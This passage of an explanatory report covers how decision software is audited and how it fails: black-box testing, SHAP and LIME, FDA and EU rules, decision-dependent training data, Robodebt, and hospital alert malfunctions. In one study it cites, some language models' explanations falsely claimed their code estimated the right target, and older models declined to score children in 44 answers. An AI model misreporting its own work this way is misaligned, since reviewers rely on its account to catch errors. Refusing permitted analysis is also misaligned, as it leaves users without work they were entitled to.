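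The same study planted other relationships in larger networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including 12 that used only the network's predictions. The largest network had 38,401 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor would not have to disclose its weights for such an audit. These networks are small and the patients simulated, but the stroke study had a similar result on real data, with GPT-6 Astra describing two neural networks about equally well with and without their weights.

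The biased network also shows why testing predictions against outcomes is not enough. If a hospital checked the network's predictions against new records that left out the same deaths, they would look accurate. GPT-6 Astra could find the bias because it compared the predictions with one another instead of with outcomes.

### What testing leaves open

A tester can try only some of the possible inputs. The stroke models use 25 facts about each patient, and the 21 yes-or-no facts alone would allow about two million combinations if none excluded each other. A computer could run them all, but someone would still have to decide which answers are wrong. By contrast, a doctor can look through all 216 groups of patients that the hypertension program distinguishes.

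Tests are most likely to miss a flaw that affects very few inputs. Suppose a model changed its answer only for patients aged exactly 71 with a systolic pressure of exactly 163. All the audits described above would probably miss this, whereas in a short program the condition would be a line that anyone could read. Such a flaw is unlikely to arise by accident in a smooth neural network, but a dishonest developer could put one there.

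Testers can also miss a flaw because nobody thinks to look for it. Language models reduce this problem. GPT-6 Astra found seven of the eight reversed risk factors without a list of what to check, so it would probably notice a pneumonia model that treats asthma as protective. However, its prompt asked for effects that contradict medical knowledge. Liu and Yang point out that their study does not show what a language model finds when nobody names the kind of flaw. A cost target, for example, fits none of the three kinds in the prompt.

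Even with a correct description of a model, an auditor must still judge whether its patterns are true of patients. In the eight original stroke models, GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships that were not established risk factors. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. Readable code has the same limitation, as the potassium rule in the hypertension program shows.

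Correcting a black box is harder than finding its flaw, because there is no single line to change. In the simulation study, Liu and Yang told GPT-6 Astra which group was affected and asked it to edit the weights to raise that group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With a calculator, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but also shifted everyone else's by 0.2 on average. A script that edited the weights did slightly better.

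The owner can more easily leave the black-box network unchanged and add a readable rule that raises its output by 1.6 for women farmers over 65. The stroke study created its flaws with rules of this kind, and the opposite rules would remove them. This works only for flaws that someone has already found and measured, and the owner has to change the rule whenever they retrain the network.

### What SHAP and LIME compute

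Post-hoc explanation methods also test a black box, by feeding it altered inputs and summarising the outputs. Their omissions are easiest to see when the model is simple enough to read. For example, the last line of the clinic's function flags patients aged 35 or over with a body mass index of at least 25, and SHAP might be used to explain why it flagged a 50-year-old with an index of 30.

SHAP compares the patient with a group of other people. Suppose half of them are 35 or over and, independently, half have an index of at least 25, so the function flags 25% of them. SHAP first sets everyone's age to the patient's, which raises the share flagged to 50%, a gain of 0.25. It then also sets everyone's index to the patient's, which raises the share to 100%, a gain of 0.5. In the opposite order, the gain is 0.25 for the index and 0.5 for age. A field's SHAP value is its average gain over all possible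 orders, so both fields get 0.375. Added to the starting 0.25, these values give the patient's result of 1.

In general, the SHAP value of field i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of fields that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the model's average output when those fields have the patient's values and the other fields have values from the comparison group. With many fields there are too many orders to try them all, so the software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut.

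The calculation is exact in this example, but the results are easy to misread. In each row of the table, half of the comparison group is 35 or over.

| Patient | Share of the group with an index of at least 25 | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, index 30 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Aged 50, index 30 | 80% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Aged 30, index 22 | 50% | −0.125 | −0.125 |

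The first two rows describe the same patient and the same function. Age looks three times as important as weight in the second row only because more people in the comparison group are overweight. The third row describes a patient whom the function does not flag. Raising this patient's index alone would not change that, because the patient is also too young, but someone reading the values might conclude that it would help. None of the values shows the thresholds of 35 and 25 or the fact that a patient must meet both conditions.

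LIME fits its simple model to altered copies of the patient's record, and the copies closest to the original count most, so the explanation depends on how "close" is defined. If the copies that count are all aged between 40 and 60 with an index between 26 and 34, the function flags all of them, and LIME gives neither field any weight. If more distant copies also count, both fields get weight. LIME also generates the copies at random, so a second run can give different weights.

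Both methods can also create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, because they change fields separately. A model's output for such a patient means little, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that classified real people by race but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. The explanations then often attributed the decisions to the field used in the harmless rule.

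SHAP and LIME are still useful for suggesting what to test next, but to describe the whole model, an auditor can fit one formula to its outputs and measure how well they match. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra's formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formulas. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so they would be of little help to a reviewer who found the original model too complicated.

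### What the law asks for

American and European law distinguish access to the code from an understanding of the decision. In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions is a medical device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The current guidance on these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The fourth condition requires the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

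For software to meet this condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. The FDA does not ask for the code. Its guidance gives the example of a tool, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The tool fails the condition because doctors cannot tell which information it uses, whether its training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

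A well-documented black box might therefore meet the condition, while a page of unexplained Python might not. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an industry briefing, an official says software that uses a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Readable rules should make this easier, because a program that follows a guideline can show which of the guideline's criteria the patient meets. But even readable code fails the condition if the decision is urgent, because the FDA assumes the professional won't have time to review it.

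Software that fails the condition remains a regulated device, and the agency may require evidence that it is safe and effective before the company can sell it. American law therefore lets doctors use recommendations whose basis they cannot review.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns the person affected by a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

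The Court of Justice ruled that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company can work this out by changing the inputs, even if its model is a black box.

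The Austrian court's expert had wanted her to have much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year. She could have read the procedure in the formula and used the list to test whether the company really followed it. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to all of this. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. The authority may therefore be able to audit the algorithm even when the customer receives only an explanation.

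Experts can therefore audit black-box predictions by testing them, which works well for many flaws even without access to the weights. But testing finds only the flaws that someone's questions, data or search program can reach, and it cannot rule out flaws on untried inputs. If a program is short enough to read in full, an expert can also find a wrong rule without having suspected it, and correct it directly.

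## How can readable code still make wrong decisions?

Reviewers check a program by comparing its rules with what they know about the subject. This works badly when the fault is outside the program, such as in the records behind a rule or in another system that supplies the data. Other faults are visible in the code but remain because nobody with the right knowledge reads it, or because the people who notice them can't get them fixed.

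### Predicting the wrong thing

American child welfare agencies run hotlines for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to open an investigation, which can lead to services such as counselling and home visits. A program meant to help with this decision should estimate how much danger a child is in if nobody investigates. The agency's records can't show this directly, because workers investigated many of the children and the services may have prevented further harm.

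An invented example shows how such records cause a model to make errors. The table shows how many children were the subject of a new call within six months.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Not investigated | 45 of 100 (45%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| All records | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) |

The workers recognised that group A was at risk and investigated nine in ten of those children. A model trained on all the records therefore ranks group A slightly below group B. An agency that followed this ranking would turn away children who, without an investigation, are three times as likely to be the subject of another call. This is called decision dependency, because the recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project arose in the same way.

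In symbols, the agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without an investigation for children with the recorded facts X. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the workers decided. The usual remedy is to train only on the children nobody investigated, marked T = 0:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the example, this gives the right answers, 45% and 15%. The equation depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the records must contain everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the children's risk. If workers investigated some families because of something they heard on the phone and never wrote down, the remaining children were safer than their records suggest, and the model will underestimate the risk. Second, the workers must have left some children of every kind uninvestigated, so that the model has examples of each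 kind to learn from.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models deal with this problem when they write code to train a predictive model. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six older (including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and five newer (including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5). Besides the hotline setting, there was one where the code had to predict patients' healthcare costs if they did not join a programme of extra care, and another where it had to predict jobseekers' earnings if they received no training.

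Each model answered seven versions of the prompt 30 times in each setting. All the prompts described the data, and the hotline prompts also stated that investigated families were referred to services. The basic version asked for a model of new calls to "inform future screening decisions", and the other six added guidance. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the code without running it. One of the researchers checked 105 of its grades for the newer models and agreed with 104.

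The table shows the share of answers whose code estimated the outcome without the intervention. Each cell lists the figure for the older models first, then the newer ones. The figures exclude 44 answers in which older models declined to score individual children.

| Guidance added to the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
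| How decisions may affect outcomes, and how people will use the predictions | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56% / 99% | 67% / 99% | 79% / 100% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68% / 100% | 72% / 99% | 78% / 100% |
| The target in symbols, and the main assumption | 93% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| An instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
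| Symbols, assumption and instruction together | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

The newer models can solve the problem when given just a plain description of the situation. But even the lightest hint in the hotline setting includes the phrase "may have protective effects" about screening, so whoever writes it has already partly noticed the problem. An analyst who hasn't noticed it will write a prompt closer to the basic one.

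Without guidance, the results varied a lot between models. Opus 5.5 wrote suitable hotline code in 24 of 30 answers and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three newer models did so in 3 of 90 combined. All the models did best on the employment data, possibly because they remembered the solution, as the data come from a famous study that statisticians often use to teach this problem. Healthcare had the worst result, at 2%, but this may matter least because fewer than 1% of those patients had joined the programme, so leaving them in the training data would change most predictions very little. In the hotline data, by contrast, workers had investigated about half the children.

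In 57% of the newer models' unguided hotline answers (86 of 150), the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. In 63 of those 86, the explanation stated that the code did not predict the risk without an investigation. A reviewer who read that would know not to use the model for screening, but might miss the problem by looking only at the code or its accuracy. False claims were rarer. In 8% of the older models' answers to the three plain-language hints (129 of 1,619), the explanation claimed that the code estimated the right target when it estimated another.

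Whether reading reveals the mistake depends on which code the reviewer gets. In the code that trains the model, the remedy can be a single line:

```python
calls = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
calls = calls[calls["screened_in"] == 0]   # only children nobody investigated
model.fit(calls[fields], calls["re_referred"])
```

Without the second line, the code still runs, and the resulting model will probably predict the recorded outcomes better, because it learned from them. A programmer who knows about decision dependency can check for the line in seconds. A social worker who receives only the finished rules can't tell whether the line was included, because a rule such as "two or more earlier calls add 0.3" doesn't show which children it was based on. The social worker might still notice that a known danger lowers the score, as the doctors noticed with asthma.

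Even when the code is correct, a subject expert still has to judge whether its assumptions hold. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on people without the intervention, just 21% of their answers named any of the assumptions that make this valid. Hotline workers are most likely to know whether they act on information that isn't in the record, which could violate one of those assumptions. Training this way also doesn't fix a poorly chosen outcome, such as healthcare costs in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

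### A rule that rests on 17 people

A rule can look sensible but have little evidence to support it. In the founder study, the rule with the highest lift selects founders of security companies who have held a technical security job. Mahesh and colleagues report a lift of 6.54 and a coverage of 0.38%, which is 17 of the 4,500 founders. Since 9% of all founders succeeded, a lift of 6.54 means a success rate of 59%, or 10 of the 17. Seventeen is below the study's minimum, so either the filter removed this rule before the team fitted the final weights, or the team did not enforce the minimum.

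If each of the 17 founders had a 9% chance of success, one or two would succeed on average, and ten or more would succeed by luck only about once in 2.7 million tries. But that calculation is only valid for a rule written before anyone looked at the data. GPT-5.2 wrote this rule in the second round, after seeing examples of founders, and may have chosen the combination because several of the successful ones shared it.

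Picking the best of many rules also favors rules that did well by luck. Suppose 1,000 worthless rules each matched 17 founders. Two or three of them would still match at least six successes, which gives a lift of 3.9 or more. The security rule does better than that, so its lift is probably partly real, but nobody can tell how much. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 36% to 78%, even before allowing for how the rule was chosen. For the rule about earlier listings and company sales, which matches 142 founders, the interval is 21% to 35%.

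Reading the code would not reveal any of this. Investors can easily think of reasons why security specialists build good security companies, and the rule would look exactly the same if it matched 1,700 founders. The software that tests the rules already has the missing numbers, however, and could print them as a comment:

```python
# matches 17 of 4,500 founders, of whom 10 succeeded
```

An investor who saw that comment would probably ask for a test on new founders before relying on the rule.

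### Worse for some groups than for others

Anyone who reads the hypertension program that GPT-4o wrote can confirm that it uses neither race nor sex. That rules out one kind of discrimination, but the program may still work better for some patients than for others. Aldeia and colleagues measured this on their 300 test patients. AUPRC and AUC in the table show how well the program ranks the patients within one group.

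| Group | Patients | True cases | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 70 | 26 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Black men | 37 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| White women | 97 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| White men | 69 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Other women | 16 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Other men | 11 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Aldeia and colleagues conclude that the program does best for white men and worst for Black and white women. In the four larger groups, this is true of AUPRC, but AUC is lower for Black patients of both sexes than for white patients, and lowest for Black men.

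The two measures disagree partly because AUPRC depends on how common the condition is. A random ranking would score about 0.37 for Black women but only 0.18 for white women, so the same AUPRC of 0.82 is a better result for white women. The last two rows mean almost nothing, because with a single true case, the AUPRC is 1 if that patient ranks first and about 0.5 if the patient ranks second. Even the larger groups have only 13 to 26 true cases each, so chance could explain some of the differences between them. A hospital would need to test more patients and compare how many cases the program misses in each group at the cut-off the hospital plans to use.

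The code offers some clues about where to look for mistakes. The first rule, for example, requires at least two high readings while the patient is taking three drugs. Suppose two patients have equally stubborn hypertension, but one sees a doctor four times a year and the other only once. The first patient will have two high readings within months, while the second may not have them until the following year. A reader can therefore predict that the program will be slower to find people who rarely see a doctor. But the code doesn't show which groups those people belong to, or how many cases the program misses as a result.

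### Public benefits: rules that people could have read

Benefits agencies have run readable rules on a large scale for decades without language models, and some of the rules were badly wrong. In September 2004, Colorado launched a system to decide who qualified for Medicaid, food assistance and other benefits. State programmers translated the policies into "decision tables" that the software applied. Citron (2008) reports in *Technological Due Process* that the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables by April 2007.

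One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that did not exist in law. Another rejected pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Other rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food assistance to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. In the samples they examined, state auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food assistance applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases.

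The state programmers could read the tables they wrote and maintained, but they often did not know the policies well enough to see what was wrong. A Medicaid specialist who read the cancer rule would probably have noticed the income limit at once. Claimants saw only the decision, and Citron points out that they could not tell whether a refusal came from a wrong rule or from wrong facts about them. An appeal did not necessarily help, because hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right.

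A wrong rule could also stay in place long after someone found it. A newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state didn't correct it until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered made-up facts to get the right result. This helped claimants but put false information into the state's records, which would mislead anyone who later tried to learn rules from those records.

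With Colorado's tables, unlike a black box, programmers who knew about a mistake could change that rule alone and describe the change in release notes. Citron could later use those notes to show what had gone wrong. Reading the rules could have prevented much of the damage, but only if someone who knew the law had checked 900 or more of them against it before the launch.

Language models make the same kind of translation mistakes. Citron warns that programmers may be tempted to oversimplify the food assistance rule for unemployed adults without children, which limits them to three months of assistance but has six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. In the study by Yan and colleagues, o3 oversimplified the definition of diabetes in much the same way. State agencies are already experimenting with AI for benefits, and *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions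 one agency's claim that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules.

In Australia, the problem was a policy that the software carried out correctly. From 2015, the government used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to look for people who had received too much in benefits because they had not declared all their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared:

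```python
average = annual_income / 26
suspected = max(0, average - declared_this_fortnight)
```

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. People who could not provide evidence to the contrary when asked received a demand for repayment.

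Anyone who knows that casual workers' earnings vary can see the flaw in those two lines, and lawyers saw it without reading any code. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that the scheme still recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

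Officials kept the problem from the people who could have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the finding of an earlier public inquiry, a Royal Commission, that the proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during a 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman decided that the system complied with the law, and the system resumed after a pause.

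Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme still continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging.

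Publishing the rule and the legal advice together in 2015 would have made the concealment much harder. Readable code alone would not have been enough, because the experts who understood the rule had no power to stop it. A language model asked to write an averaging function would have written it correctly, and a reviewer who compared the function with its instructions would have approved it.

### Alerts that stopped without an error

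A rule can be right on the day a doctor approves it and fail later without any change to its text. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's record system reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In Python, the rule would look roughly like this:

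```python
AMIODARONE = 40

def suggest_thyroid_test(p):
    return (months_on_drug(p, AMIODARONE) >= 12
            and months_since_thyroid_test(p) >= 12)
```

In November 2009, the record system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. New patients would not have triggered a reminder in their first year, so at first nothing seemed wrong. Reminders then became gradually less frequent as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the problem by accident in February 2013, when the reminder did not appear during a demonstration. By then, the system had failed to show an estimated 9,774 reminders, some of which would have been repeats for the same patient.

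A heart specialist who read this rule in 2012 would have found nothing wrong with it, because its medical logic was correct and no one can tell which drug the number 40 refers to without the hospital's drug list. A test that fed the function an invented patient with drug code 40 would also have passed. To reveal the fault, a tester had to prescribe amiodarone to a test patient in the live system and wait for the reminder, which is more or less what happened in the demonstration.

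In the second case, reading the rule would have revealed the fault immediately. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for young children, and an alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds. Someone, apparently by mistake, added conditions to the rule on the child's sex and on whether the child smoked. Neither condition had a value to match, so both were always false and the alert stopped appearing. Over 850 days, about 177,000 alerts, again including many repeats, failed to appear.

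Any doctor who read the rule would have asked why it checked whether a two-year-old smoked. But nobody knew the rule had changed, so nobody had a reason to reread it. Staff were supposed to log their edits, but the log had no entry for this one, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. A system that stored every version and showed each change to a second person would probably have caught the mistake on the first day.

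The other two failures produced too many alerts, and doctors complained almost at once. In the first, a software upgrade filled the record of a healthy two-month-old boy with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests. In the second, a separate service that sorts drugs into classes malfunctioned after a restart and stopped placing any drugs in the class that includes aspirin. For 19 days, an alert recommended drugs from that class for heart patients who were already taking them. The alert's rule was fine, and the hospital took several weeks to trace the fault to the classification service.

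These failures are common, although nobody has measured how common. Of 29 hospital information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one, but they were volunteers from a mailing list. A larger study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* by Wright, Ai and colleagues, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in designing it, and new codes that nobody had added to it. Staff discovered most of the failures through user complaints, so the study probably undercounts alerts that never appeared, since doctors rarely complain about those.

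After the accidental discovery about amiodarone, the Boston team graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared each day over several years. The graphs showed that the lead alert had dropped to zero for two-year-olds but continued for other ages. A hospital could monitor a black-box model the same way, because the method requires only the number of alerts, not the rule that produces them.

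## Do experts find the errors when they review?

Any doctor who read the lead alert in Boston would have been puzzled that it checked whether a two-year-old smoked, but no doctor read it. To find such faults, a reviewer has to know the subject well enough to know what a rule should be, and read code well enough to see what the rule is. Researchers have studied both skills, though mostly with materials other than decision code.

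### Subject knowledge without the code

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) surveyed ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. An older language model, Llama 3.1, had written and run code for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of marketing and sales data for an invented TV company. For each task, the participants read a description of the model's method and results and listed the shortcomings. A note warned them each time that the AI often makes mistakes, and the top three participants earned $6 on top of the basic $8.

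The participants never saw the code, only plain-English descriptions that Virk and Liu had checked by hand and corrected where they didn't match it. The survey therefore tests whether people can judge an accurate explanation, and it can't show how well they would have judged the Python.

No flaw was one that the participants found consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

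| Task | Flaw | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | The model tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | The model ignored the season and holidays | A minority |
| Add variables that help predict sales | The model left out useful ones | Nobody |
| Find the marketing mix with the highest sales | The model never went beyond amounts the company had already tried | Nobody |

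Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Marketers know that holidays affect sales, so most participants had the knowledge to spot the second flaw but didn't apply it to a technical text. The hypertension program that GPT-4o wrote similarly omits any check for heart failure or kidney disease.

But some of the flaws are debatable. Virk and Liu count the last one as a failure of critical thinking, but a statistician might defend the model's choice, because predictions become unreliable outside the range of the data. The survey also had no comparison group of data analysts, who might have missed many of the same things.

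In a second survey, 18 new participants read descriptions that set out the method in separate steps. For half the tasks, they also saw two alternatives to each step. With the steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in seven comparisons. When people also saw the alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, although the extra flaws people found there had little to do with the alternatives they saw.

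Code also sets out its steps one at a time, so it might have the same advantage for someone who can read it, but neither survey tested this.

### Specialists judging a model's rules

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, gave experts something closer to the rules of a decision program. A language model proposed 61 rules about which factors lead to good results, each with a reason and a confidence score. The subjects included databases, compilers, cars, life expectancy and software project management. Nine specialists, with 2 to 30 years of experience, reviewed the rules for their own field. They accepted 47, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5.

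The rejected rule concerned PostgreSQL, a database. Two of its settings protect data if the computer crashes. The rule recommended keeping the second on whenever the first is off. The specialist replied that this makes no sense if the aim is to limit the damage, though it sounds like a sensible precaution to someone who doesn't know the database.

Srinivasan and Menzies take the verdicts as a sign that the experts did not accept the rules without scrutiny. But there was no answer key, so the counts can't show how good the reviewing was. The experts questioned 14 of the 61 rules. If 20 rules were wrong, they accepted at least six wrong ones, and if all 61 were right, they questioned 14 good ones. The rules were also written in English, so the experts did not have to read any code.

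The study tested the review indirectly by using the reviewed rules to guide a search for high-scoring entries in eight datasets. This search was among the best methods on seven of them. The same language model without the rules was among the best on six, and a simple search algorithm that used neither a language model nor an expert was also among the best on seven. The comparison did not include the unreviewed rules, so it can't separate the value of the review from that of the rules.

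Two of the specialists reviewed the same eight rules about a simulation of software projects whose requirements keep changing. Both had published research in the area. One accepted six rules and changed two, while the other accepted six and was unsure about two. The first specialist changed a rule that more changes to the requirements raise costs and leave teams idle, objecting that the effect depends on the size of the change. The second accepted that rule as it stood, so their verdicts must have differed on three or four of the eight.

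The disagreement did no harm in this case because the typical search ended at the same result with either set of rules. Disagreement matters more when a program decides individual cases. If one doctor accepts a threshold of 35 and another changes it to 40, patients aged 35 to 39 get different treatment depending on who reviewed the program. A hospital could check how much its approval depends on the reviewer by having two experts review the same program separately and comparing their objections. A second reviewer catches more errors only if the two tend to miss different things, and Virk and Liu's results suggest that people often overlook the same omissions.

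### Programmers reading code

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recruited 32 software professionals from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The team had planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or a call to the wrong function. Labels marked some of the code as AI-written, although people had written all of it.

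The participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. For one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But they did not seem to read the labelled code in more detail. The eyes move across a page in jumps, which are short when someone reads line by line and long when someone skims, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Many participants still believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

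The study can't show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted faults people found. They told participants in advance that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The team cites earlier research in which people who spent longer on faulty code found more of the bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

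The interviews suggest that reviewers' expectations affect which errors they look for. Twenty participants said they used the same criteria for all the code, and twelve said they used different ones for the labelled parts. People who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while people who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. A hospital programmer who trusts AI could easily miss a wrong threshold in a neatly written function.

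Each label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 people used the prompt in their review. Some checked whether the code followed it. This is a good way to find code that departs from its instructions, but it can't show that the instructions are wrong, as they were with Robodebt.

### Scientists, who need both skills

Scientists who write their own software know their subject and can usually read at least some code. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at the University of Michigan about how they check code from tools such as ChatGPT. Eleven run the code and look at the output. Five read it line by line, and only two mentioned systematic tests. Four rely partly on the chatbot's explanation of the code, which O'Brien calls circular, because the explanation may be as wrong as the code.

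Most of the researchers were confident that they could catch errors, but some of their chat logs contained errors they had missed. One researcher had asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the methods section of a scientific paper. The program had to smooth a signal, by replacing each measurement with an average of the measurements around it, and merge bursts of activity that were close together. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines of code that ran but averaged over a window twice as long as intended. A block with the comment "merge close bursts" did not merge anything. The researcher accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

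An invented function shows how a window can end up twice as long as intended:

```python
def smooth(signal, window):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(signal)):
        nearby = signal[max(0, i - window) : i + window + 1]
        result.append(sum(nearby) / len(nearby))
    return result

smoothed = smooth(signal, window=50)
```

The fourth line takes 50 measurements before the current one and 50 after it, so the function averages 101. A scientist who wants to average 50 will see `window=50` in the last line and be satisfied. A programmer would see what the fourth line does but might assume that 101 was intended. The output looks like a smooth curve either way, so glancing at it would probably not reveal the mistake. The mistake would be easy to find with a test, for example by smoothing a signal that is zero except at one point and counting how many values change.

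Another researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a 250-line script that recorded from a camera. The new version left out the lines that turned the cameras on, and the researcher discovered the next day that the script had collected no data overnight. This was another omission, and comparing the two versions would have shown it at once.

O'Brien's 14 interviews can't give a reliable rate of missed errors, and she did not set out to measure one. For a rough idea, she cites an earlier experiment in which people with moderate programming experience checked ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and missed the incorrect information in 39% of the answers. That figure may not apply to a short program with a dozen rules, because the answers mixed code with explanation and came from an early version of ChatGPT.

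Some evidence suggests that subject knowledge matters more than coding skill when people work with an AI agent. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users' subject expertise correlated with success and recovery from errors more strongly than their coding proficiency did. But this was not an experiment, and experts may have done better because they gave clearer instructions. Recovering from an error is also easier than finding one, because a crash makes it obvious that something is wrong.

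### When seeing the model makes people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They tested the expectation that people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see its rules. All the models gave the same predictions, but some participants could see how their model worked and others could not. The models also had either few inputs or many.

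People who could see inside the model were no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This seriously undermines the assumption that visible rules automatically improve checking.

This result bears more on how people use a model than on how they review one, though. The participants were laypeople estimating apartment prices, who had to decide how far to trust a prediction about one apartment. Someone reviewing a program before its release instead looks for rules that are wrong for anyone. The result is a good reason not to expect a busy doctor to catch mistakes just because the code appears next to each recommendation. It is a weaker reason to doubt a specialist who has an afternoon to review 15 lines, although it does show that the benefit has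 to be tested.

### Following the AI's choices

Many decisions in code have more than one reasonable answer, and an expert who reviews them is supposed to choose. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts do. It asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

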